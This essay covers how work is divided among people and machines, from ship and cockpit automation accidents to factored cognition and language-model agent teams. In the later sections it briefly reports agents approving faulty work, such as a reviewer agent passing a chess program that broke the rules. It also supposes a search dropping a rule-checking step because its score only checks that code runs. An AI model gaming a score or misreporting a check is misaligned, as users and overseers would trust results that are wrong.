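The NTSB found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose soon after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which ignores wind and current. It sounded a brief alarm and then showed the letters "DR" in small type on its screen. The autopilot went on steering by the dead-reckoning positions as if they were satellite positions.

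The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as required, but took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. This removed the check that the triangle of bearing lines provides, because a pair of coordinates always gives a single point, even when it is wrong.

The error also grew too slowly to attract attention. The ship drifted 17 miles off course over about 33 hours, or roughly half a mile between hourly positions.

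The autopilot's designers had included an alarm that would sound if the GPS position differed too much from the autopilot's own dead reckoning. But the GPS receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed.

The bridge still had a working, independent source of positions, a receiver for the radio navigation system Loran-C. Its positions increasingly differed from those on the chart, but the officers didn't compare them regularly. When the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one, he took it for the buoy that marked the way to Boston, but it was probably a different one. Later, the second officer told the captain he had seen the next buoy, although he had not.

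The officers could still look outside, but GPS let them plot a position without doing so. On the *Palau*, the crew would have had nothing to plot until someone sighted a landmark. The NTSB blamed the officers' reliance on the automation, but also their training, the design of the system and the procedures for using it. A larger warning would have helped, as would a rule that every position include one observation from a source other than GPS.

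### The *John S. McCain* and the hidden handover

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* was approaching Singapore through one of the world's busiest straits. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, so he ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the next station. This was a sensible way to divide the work, much like the changes the *Palau*'s team made when its gyrocompass failed.

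But the sailors had to carry it out on touch screens. They mistakenly transferred the steering along with the throttles, and the helmsman reported that he could no longer steer. The rudder had returned to the centre, and the ship began to turn left. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only one of the two propellers, because the controls on the screen were no longer linked. This made the ship turn faster. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the ship crossed in front of the tanker *Alnic MC*, and the collision killed ten sailors.

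When a bridge has a wheel and a separate pair of throttle levers, everyone there can tell who is steering and who controls the engines by where each person is standing. They can also see whether the levers are in different positions, and the sailor holding them can feel it. On the *McCain*, this information appeared as labels and settings on a screen. The mode the crew was using also let one station take control of the steering without approval from anyone at the other.

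The new arrangement let every station control every function so that the crew could keep going if one station broke down. This flexibility also let the captain divide the work differently, but made it harder to see how the sailors had divided it.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the steering mode as a contributing factor. Some of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from another ship with different controls. The captain had not planned to call the full Sea and Anchor Detail to the bridge until 6 a.m., about half an hour after the collision. Better controls or more people who knew the system might have prevented the mistake.

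The Navy then asked its crews what they wanted, and physical throttles topped the list. In August 2019 it announced that it would fit them to destroyers with this touch-screen system. Its engineers did not remove the screens altogether, but used sailors' experience at sea to correct part of the design.

### Fewer people and more automation

Airlines and manufacturers have considered a bigger change, letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that two are always at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of single-pilot cruising and of flights with only one pilot aboard, and published the results in June 2025. The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, they could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two.

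Some of the reasons were physical. A pilot flying alone may fall ill, become drowsy or need the toilet, and a colleague who has just woken up may not think clearly for several minutes. The researchers were also worried about losing cross-checking. In the altitude procedure, for example, pointing at the window achieves nothing if nobody is in the other seat. A computer could compare the setting with a digital copy of the controller's instruction, but somebody would have to design that comparison and test how it fails.

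The study, which applies to existing cockpits, shows that nobody has yet made the case that flying with one pilot is safe enough. It does not show that doing so is dangerous. It also helps identify the work a second pilot does, much of which is easy to overlook because it consists of noticing other people's mistakes.

A 2021 study by British and Danish accident investigators gives a more favourable picture of automation on ships. The investigators interviewed and observed officers who used electronic charts, which show the ship's position continuously, so the officers no longer had to wait for the next fix. The officers valued this highly and said it reduced their workload. But they found many of the system's alarms a nuisance and made little use of some of its automatic safety functions. As with the airline checklist, people used the tool differently from how its designers had intended.

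A similar accident happened in October 2024, when the New Zealand Navy's survey ship *Manawanui* struck a reef off Samoa and sank. Everyone aboard survived. The Navy's inquiry found that the crew had left the autopilot on. When the ship didn't respond to their commands, they thought the thruster controls had failed. Someone had to look at a panel to see that the autopilot was on, and nobody checked it in time.

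### Accidents are a biased sample

Accident reports are a poor way to judge whether new designs usually make things worse. Investigators study the *Royal Majesty* because it ran aground, but they don't write reports on the many ships that GPS helped reach port safely, or on the collisions that an electronic display prevented. A comparison also has to include the failures of older methods.

Voluntary reports are also biased, and Degani and Wiener warned of this in the ones they used. Hutchins insisted on watching ordinary flights partly for this reason, and he found that much of the work with automated aircraft went well. He lists benefits that would be hard to give up, such as automatic landings when pilots can't see the runway.

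Accident reports can show how a design fails, but to learn whether it improves safety overall, researchers need accident rates per flight or per hour, with and without it. The NTSB made such a comparison in 2010 for about 8,000 small piston-engined aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, some with conventional dials and some with electronic displays. Those with electronic displays had fewer accidents overall but a higher rate of fatal ones.

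The displays may not have caused either difference, because the aircraft with electronic displays made more long trips and flew more often in poor weather. The NTSB concluded that the new equipment had not yet measurably improved safety, and recommended training pilots on the particular displays they would use.

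## Does the lesson carry over to tasks that have no inherited procedure?

The people who redesigned bridges and cockpits knew what the crew was supposed to produce. A landing speed is right or wrong for a given weight, and a ship is either in the channel or out of it. A new task may have no accepted procedure, and people may not agree on what counts as a good answer.

In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, Latour describes how a traditional psychologist could object to Hutchins. The psychologist might accept that a crew can share the thinking when "mere" quartermasters apply what others already know, but argue that the great minds behind their charts and instruments worked differently. In a note, Latour says that establishing a new species of mockingbird takes different skills from recognising a bird as a mockingbird.

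Latour rejects the objection because he credits discoveries to communities too. He regrets that Hutchins made so little use of the research on this, even though the university's science studies group worked about 200 metres from Hutchins's building.

One of Latour's great minds is Urbain Le Verrier, the French astronomer who in 1846 used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be. He relied on decades of other people's observations. In Berlin, Johann Galle looked through a telescope and called out the stars he saw, while Heinrich d'Arrest checked each one against a new star chart. They found Neptune on their first night of searching, within a degree of the predicted place.

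Galle and d'Arrest could split their work much as a bearing taker and a plotter do, because they could check each star against a chart. Le Verrier had no such ready-made division. He first had to decide that an unseen planet was a better explanation than a mistake in the tables or in the law of gravity. So Latour is right that nobody found Neptune alone, but it doesn't follow that someone could have planned in advance how to share the work.

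### Laboratories that change their own tools

Nancy Nersessian, who studies how scientists think, tested Hutchins's approach on research of this kind. In the early 2000s, she and her colleagues at Georgia Tech began long field studies of biomedical engineering laboratories. They described each laboratory as an evolving distributed cognitive system, because its tools, its problems and its members' skills all changed during the research.

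One of the laboratories grew rat nerve cells in a dish fitted with electrodes and wanted the network to learn. The cells kept firing together in bursts across the whole dish, and the researchers treated the bursts as noise and tried to suppress them. One member then built a computer simulation of the dish that showed how activity moved across the network. The group noticed that the simulated bursts followed a limited number of paths. They worked out how to measure these paths in the real dish and used the bursts as signals to train the living network.

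This supports Latour's reply, since the idea came from a group working with a dish, a model and pictures on a screen. It also shows why the work would have been hard to divide in advance. A sensible initial plan would have assigned someone to get rid of the bursts. Measuring their paths turned out to be the job that mattered, but the plan could not have included it because nobody yet thought of the paths as something to measure.

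Nersessian's studies show that research can proceed this way but not how often it does, and Hutchins's fieldwork has the same limit. Much laboratory work is also routine, such as feeding cells, calibrating instruments and labeling samples by written procedures, and a designer can divide that work.

### How factored cognition works

Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, began testing factored cognition, which splits hard thinking into small subtasks, in the late 2010s. It was partly interested in supervising artificial intelligence. If every step is small enough for a person to check, people might be able to oversee reasoning too long for anyone to follow as a whole.

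Take a school that wants to know whether replacing its 200 old light bulbs would pay for itself within two years. The work could go like this:

1. One person receives the question and, instead of answering it, writes smaller ones. How much less power does a new bulb use? How many hours a year is a bulb on? What does electricity cost? What does it cost to buy and fit a bulb?
2. Four other people each receive one of these questions, without the original. They answer 51 watts, 1,500 hours, 25 cents per kilowatt-hour and 10 dollars.
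3. If a question is still too hard, the person who receives it can split it again in the same way.
4. Someone combines the answers. Each bulb saves 0.051 × 1,500 × 0.25 ≈ 19 dollars a year, so it pays for itself in about six months.

Suppose that 80 of the school's bulbs are in cupboards and are on for only 50 hours a year. The person who answered "1,500 hours" was thinking of classrooms. The answer to the school's question is still yes, because the classroom bulbs save enough for the full replacement to pay for itself within two years. But each cupboard bulb saves only about 64 cents a year and takes nearly 16 years to pay for itself, so the school would spend 800 dollars on the cupboards to save about 51 dollars a year. Anyone who knew both the building and the purpose of the question would have suggested leaving the cupboards alone.

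A bearing taker on the *Palau* also sees only part of the task, but his team has three things that the school's helpers lack. It has a known procedure, so nobody has to invent the subtasks while the ship is moving. It has agreed formats, so "045" means the same to everyone on the phone circuit. It can also catch errors quickly, because a bad bearing usually spoils the triangle within a minute. In the bulb example, the first person had to invent the division, "a bulb" meant different things to different people, and nobody would notice a mistake until someone wondered why the cupboards had new bulbs.

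### Ought's experiments with people

In one of Ought's early experiments, programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person had ten minutes with a problem, then left notes and code for the next person, who had not seen the problem before. Some relays reached the right answer and others did not.

The relay is a hard test because every newcomer has to use part of his ten minutes to understand what the others have done. If reading the notes takes four minutes, six members do 36 minutes of new work in an hour, while one programmer working alone does nearly 60. Sailors on a bridge rarely lose time this way, since they can use a bearing without having it explained.

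In Ought's later experiment, which William Saunders and colleagues described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and other people checked them. Each participant judged whether a single step was valid without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Implausible steps exposed some of the false claims. But participants often disagreed about whether the same step was valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

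That disagreement matters more in longer arguments. If a participant wrongly rejects a valid step one time in ten, a sound five-step argument is accepted only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and a sound twenty-step argument only 12 percent. Several judges per step would help, provided the same wording doesn't mislead them all.

By 2023, Ought was giving the subtasks to language models, which produce text in response to written instructions. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), by Justin Reppert and colleagues, describes how people developed programs that split a question about a scientific paper into many small requests to a model. They ran each program, compared its answers with known correct ones, and used a display of every intermediate step to find the step that had caused a wrong answer. Then they changed that step, for example by splitting it further or giving the model more of the paper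 to read, and ran the program again.

| Task | Accuracy of the simpler program | Accuracy after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judge how well participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about papers on language technology | 38% | 69% |

These large gains came from watching a division of work fail and repairing it. By the definitions used for ships and cockpits, the result is partly designed and partly evolved, because people understood each change when they made it but hadn't foreseen the final program. They could also read what the model had received and produced at every step, a great advantage over the *Palau*'s plotter, who had to guess which line was wrong. Even so, about a third of the answers were wrong, and the repairs depended on having correct answers to compare with.

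### A million steps from one known rule

The most impressive success so far with very small subtasks also had the most complete procedure. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

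Earlier researchers had asked single models for the whole list of moves. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero. Meyerson and colleagues instead made a separate request for every move. The model received the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position, both of which went into the next request. No request contained the rest of the puzzle's history.

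The program asked for each move at least three times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs that the model had become confused. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, then requiring a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability

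1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ).

Suppose that the model errs once in 1,000 moves. If it gave a single answer per move, it would have practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. The actual run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model by 2025 standards, and made no errors.

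The formula assumes that errors are independent, but these weren't entirely independent. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, and in both wrong answers that competed with the right one, the model had mistaken the disk at the bottom of a peg for the one at the top. If a model makes such a mistake more than half the time, extra votes will make the wrong answer more likely to win. The pilots' errors weren't independent either, because they copied the same wrong speed card.

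### Who divided the puzzle?

None of the division came from the models. Every request included a rule that produces the solution:

- If the previous move was not of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it was, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they assume someone has already defined the steps. They distinguish "execution", which they tested, from "insight" into how to solve a problem, which they left for later. They also acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They show that, once someone has a good procedure, voting on each small step can make an unreliable worker reliable over a very long task.

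Voting can't show whether the procedure is right. This rule works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the models could follow it without error for 2,097,151 moves, agreeing on every one, and build the tower on the wrong peg. A person could discover the problem in a minute by trying three disks, which takes seven moves. Many new tasks have no small version on which to test a method quickly.

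Meyerson and colleagues ran a small test in which models divided the task themselves. In some requests, they asked a model to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and say how to combine the answers. In others, they asked it to choose among the proposed splits, solve the pieces, or choose among the combined answers. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers correctly 95 percent of the time, better than one model alone. This is a promising start, but the models probably did not have to invent the divisions they chose, because schoolchildren learn to split multiplication into smaller sums and textbooks are full of examples.

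### When a team does better than one model

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more varied test, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team across nine models and six sets of tasks. An agent here is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser and choose its next action based on what it finds. In the first kind of team, a coordinating agent divides the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. In the second, the agents debate as equals. The third combines these two arrangements. In the fourth, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.

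| Task | Single agent, success | Team with a coordinator, success |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% |
| Working from a computer's command line | 34% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

Averaged across all the tasks and teams, the teams performed almost exactly as well as a single agent, but some of the individual differences were very large. In financial analysis, one agent could look into regulation and news, another into company filings and a third into the effect on operations. These enquiries hardly depended on each other, so the agents could work at the same time and the coordinator could put the findings together.

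The Minecraft tasks had steps that depended on each other. To make a wall from blocks of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks on the crafting grid and made the wall. The team gave one agent the recipe, a second the job of checking what materials were available, and a third the crafting. Only the crafting job was necessary, because every agent could already see the materials and looking up a recipe took no time.

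Kim and colleagues rated the two sets of tasks as almost equally complex, 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a designer can't use complexity alone to decide whether to divide a task. It matters more whether one part can go ahead before another is finished. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Meyerson and colleagues write about ships, but the same distinction applies to a Navy crew. Two bearing takers can work at once, whereas the plotter has to wait for a bearing.

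Kim and colleagues gave the team roughly the same total amount of computing as the single agent, so each member had less, and messages between members used computing that could have gone into the task. A captain who calls more people to the bridge, by contrast, adds capacity. The poor results in Minecraft therefore show that the team was a bad use of a fixed amount of computing, but not that extra helpers always do harm.

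Kim and colleagues also report that mistakes multiplied 17 times in teams whose members worked separately, and only about 4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures, though, estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the amount of text the agents produced. The teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did. The multiplication of mistakes also didn't help predict success once the statistical analysis included other measures of coordination.

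### Can a designer predict what will work?

Shalizi complained in 1998 that people knew almost nothing about how to make groups think better, and that their ideas were at best "artisanal rules of thumb". Kim and colleagues tried to improve on this by using measurements, such as the number of tools a task requires and how often a single agent succeeds, to predict which of the five arrangements would do best. Their predictions were right for 87 percent of the cases they had set aside, compared with 20 percent for a random choice and 54 percent for a prediction based only on how capable the model was.

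This is evidence that design can rest on more than intuition. However, the cases set aside came from the same six sets of tasks, and the method is much worse at predicting actual scores, explaining little more than a third of the variation. A designer also has to try the task with a single agent first, because one of the rules is that a team rarely helps when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time.

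*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that it "appears feasible" to predict how a team is most likely to fail from its specification alone. Its examples come from agents estimating probabilities. When agents criticised each other's views, a correct minority gave way. When they worked in a chain, later agents reached a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. When they had to reach a consensus, they settled near the middle. Each failure fits the team's structure, and the first is unsurprising given that Hutchins's simulated groups agreed too soon when they were very persuasive. But these are individual cases explained afterwards. A convincing test would be to record predictions of how new teams will fail before running them.

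### Borrowed job descriptions

Many designers of agent teams have borrowed their division of work from human organisations. ChatDev, for example, gives models the roles of a small software company, including a chief executive, a programmer and a reviewer. This is a kind of inheritance, but it comes from workers whose strengths differ from those of models. A human company separates its programmers from its reviewers partly because one person has limited time and gets tired of his own code. Meyerson and colleagues advise against giving models human roles and prefer jobs as small as a single step.

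In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined failures in ChatDev and six other systems. They studied 150 records of agent teams at work, with experts labelling the failures, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 records. In one case, an agent in charge of a phone service had the information that a username had to be a phone number but did not pass it to the agent trying to log in, which did not request it. In another, a reviewer agent approved a chess program that ran but did not follow the rules of chess.

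A sailor who needed a number would probably have asked for it. A designer who copies job titles from a human organisation doesn't automatically copy the habit of asking, because people never needed it written down.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair the systems. On a set of programming tasks, ChatDev succeeded 25 percent of the time. Clearer role descriptions raised this to 34 percent, and a new structure, which sent work back for correction until it passed the chief technology officer's checks, raised it to 41 percent. As in Ought's work, watching the failures led to a better division of work. But the repaired team still failed more than half the time, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that many of the failures need more than simple fixes.

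Their list of failures comes from agents that shared a workspace and a common controller. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a 2026 taxonomy, looks at agents that belong to different people and keep their information private. Some of the earlier failures, such as losing a shared conversation, can't happen to these agents because they don't have one. New failures also appear, such as an agent never finding out that another has the ability it needs. A lesson from one division of work may therefore not apply even to another team of language models, if the members can see different things.

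Adding more members doesn't solve these problems. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and the amount of text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents. In larger teams, both the amount per agent and the total went up. This suggests that coordination eventually takes more effort than an extra member saves. But the amount of text processed doesn't measure the quality of the work, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

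### Letting a program look for the division

Instead of designing a team, a researcher can let a program try out many. AFlow, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, does this for tasks such as writing short programs, solving maths problems and answering questions about a text. It represents a division of work as a piece of code that says which requests go to a language model, in what order, and how to combine the answers. The search then repeats four steps:

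1. It picks one of the versions found so far, usually a good one.
2. It has a language model propose a change, such as adding a step that checks the answer.
3. It runs the new version on practice questions whose answers are known.
4. It records whether the change raised the score, and uses this record to choose what to try next.

On six standard question sets, the versions AFlow found scored on average 5.7 percent better than methods designed by people. Kim and colleagues cite another search method that chooses a different arrangement for each question and achieved comparable results at 6 to 45 percent of the cost.

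This looks like evolution, since the program makes local changes and keeps those that work, without an overall plan. It takes hours instead of generations because a failed attempt uses little computing and harms nobody. But people limited how the division of work could evolve by deciding beforehand which changes the program could make, what counted as a good score and which questions to practise on. Hutchins and Hazlehurst had also set a limit when they fixed the format in which their simulated shellfish gatherers could record the tides.

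A search may also settle on different patterns of collaboration from one run to the next. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) attributes this to chance and to the examples the method learned from, and so reports three separate runs for each test. If several divisions of work score about equally well, finding one shows that it works on those examples, but not that the task requires it. A researcher who wants to use it elsewhere has to test it there.

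### What the feedback has to be like

Where trials take few resources, automated search weakens the argument from inheritance, because a program can give a new task a short history of trials. New tasks also usually inherit something. Shalizi points out that modern towns run schools, hospitals and insurance offices at the same time with ordinary staff, largely because nearly everyone can read and organisations have forms, files, standard categories and written procedures. These aren't tied to a single task, so someone setting up a new office can use them on the first day. Language models have also learned from vast numbers of documents that people produced with them.

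But search needs many trials and quick scores. A program that tries 20 versions of a division of work, five times each, on 100 questions needs 10,000 scored answers, which a computer can produce in an afternoon. A bridge team that takes a fix every three minutes would need 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break, and some of the worse versions would run the ship aground. If the task were to choose research projects, and each choice took five years to judge, nobody could search this way.

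The score must also measure whether the task was done correctly. If a search counted a chess program as a success whenever the program ran, removing a step that checked the rules of chess would not lower the score, and the search might drop that step to save time. The fix triangle on the *Palau* was a better test because it depended on the ship's actual position.

In research, the right score may be part of what people are trying to find out. If the laboratory with the nerve cells had run an automated search in its early months, it would naturally have scored each arrangement by how well it suppressed the bursts. The search could have found a very efficient way to share that work, and the group would have been further from noticing that the bursts were useful.
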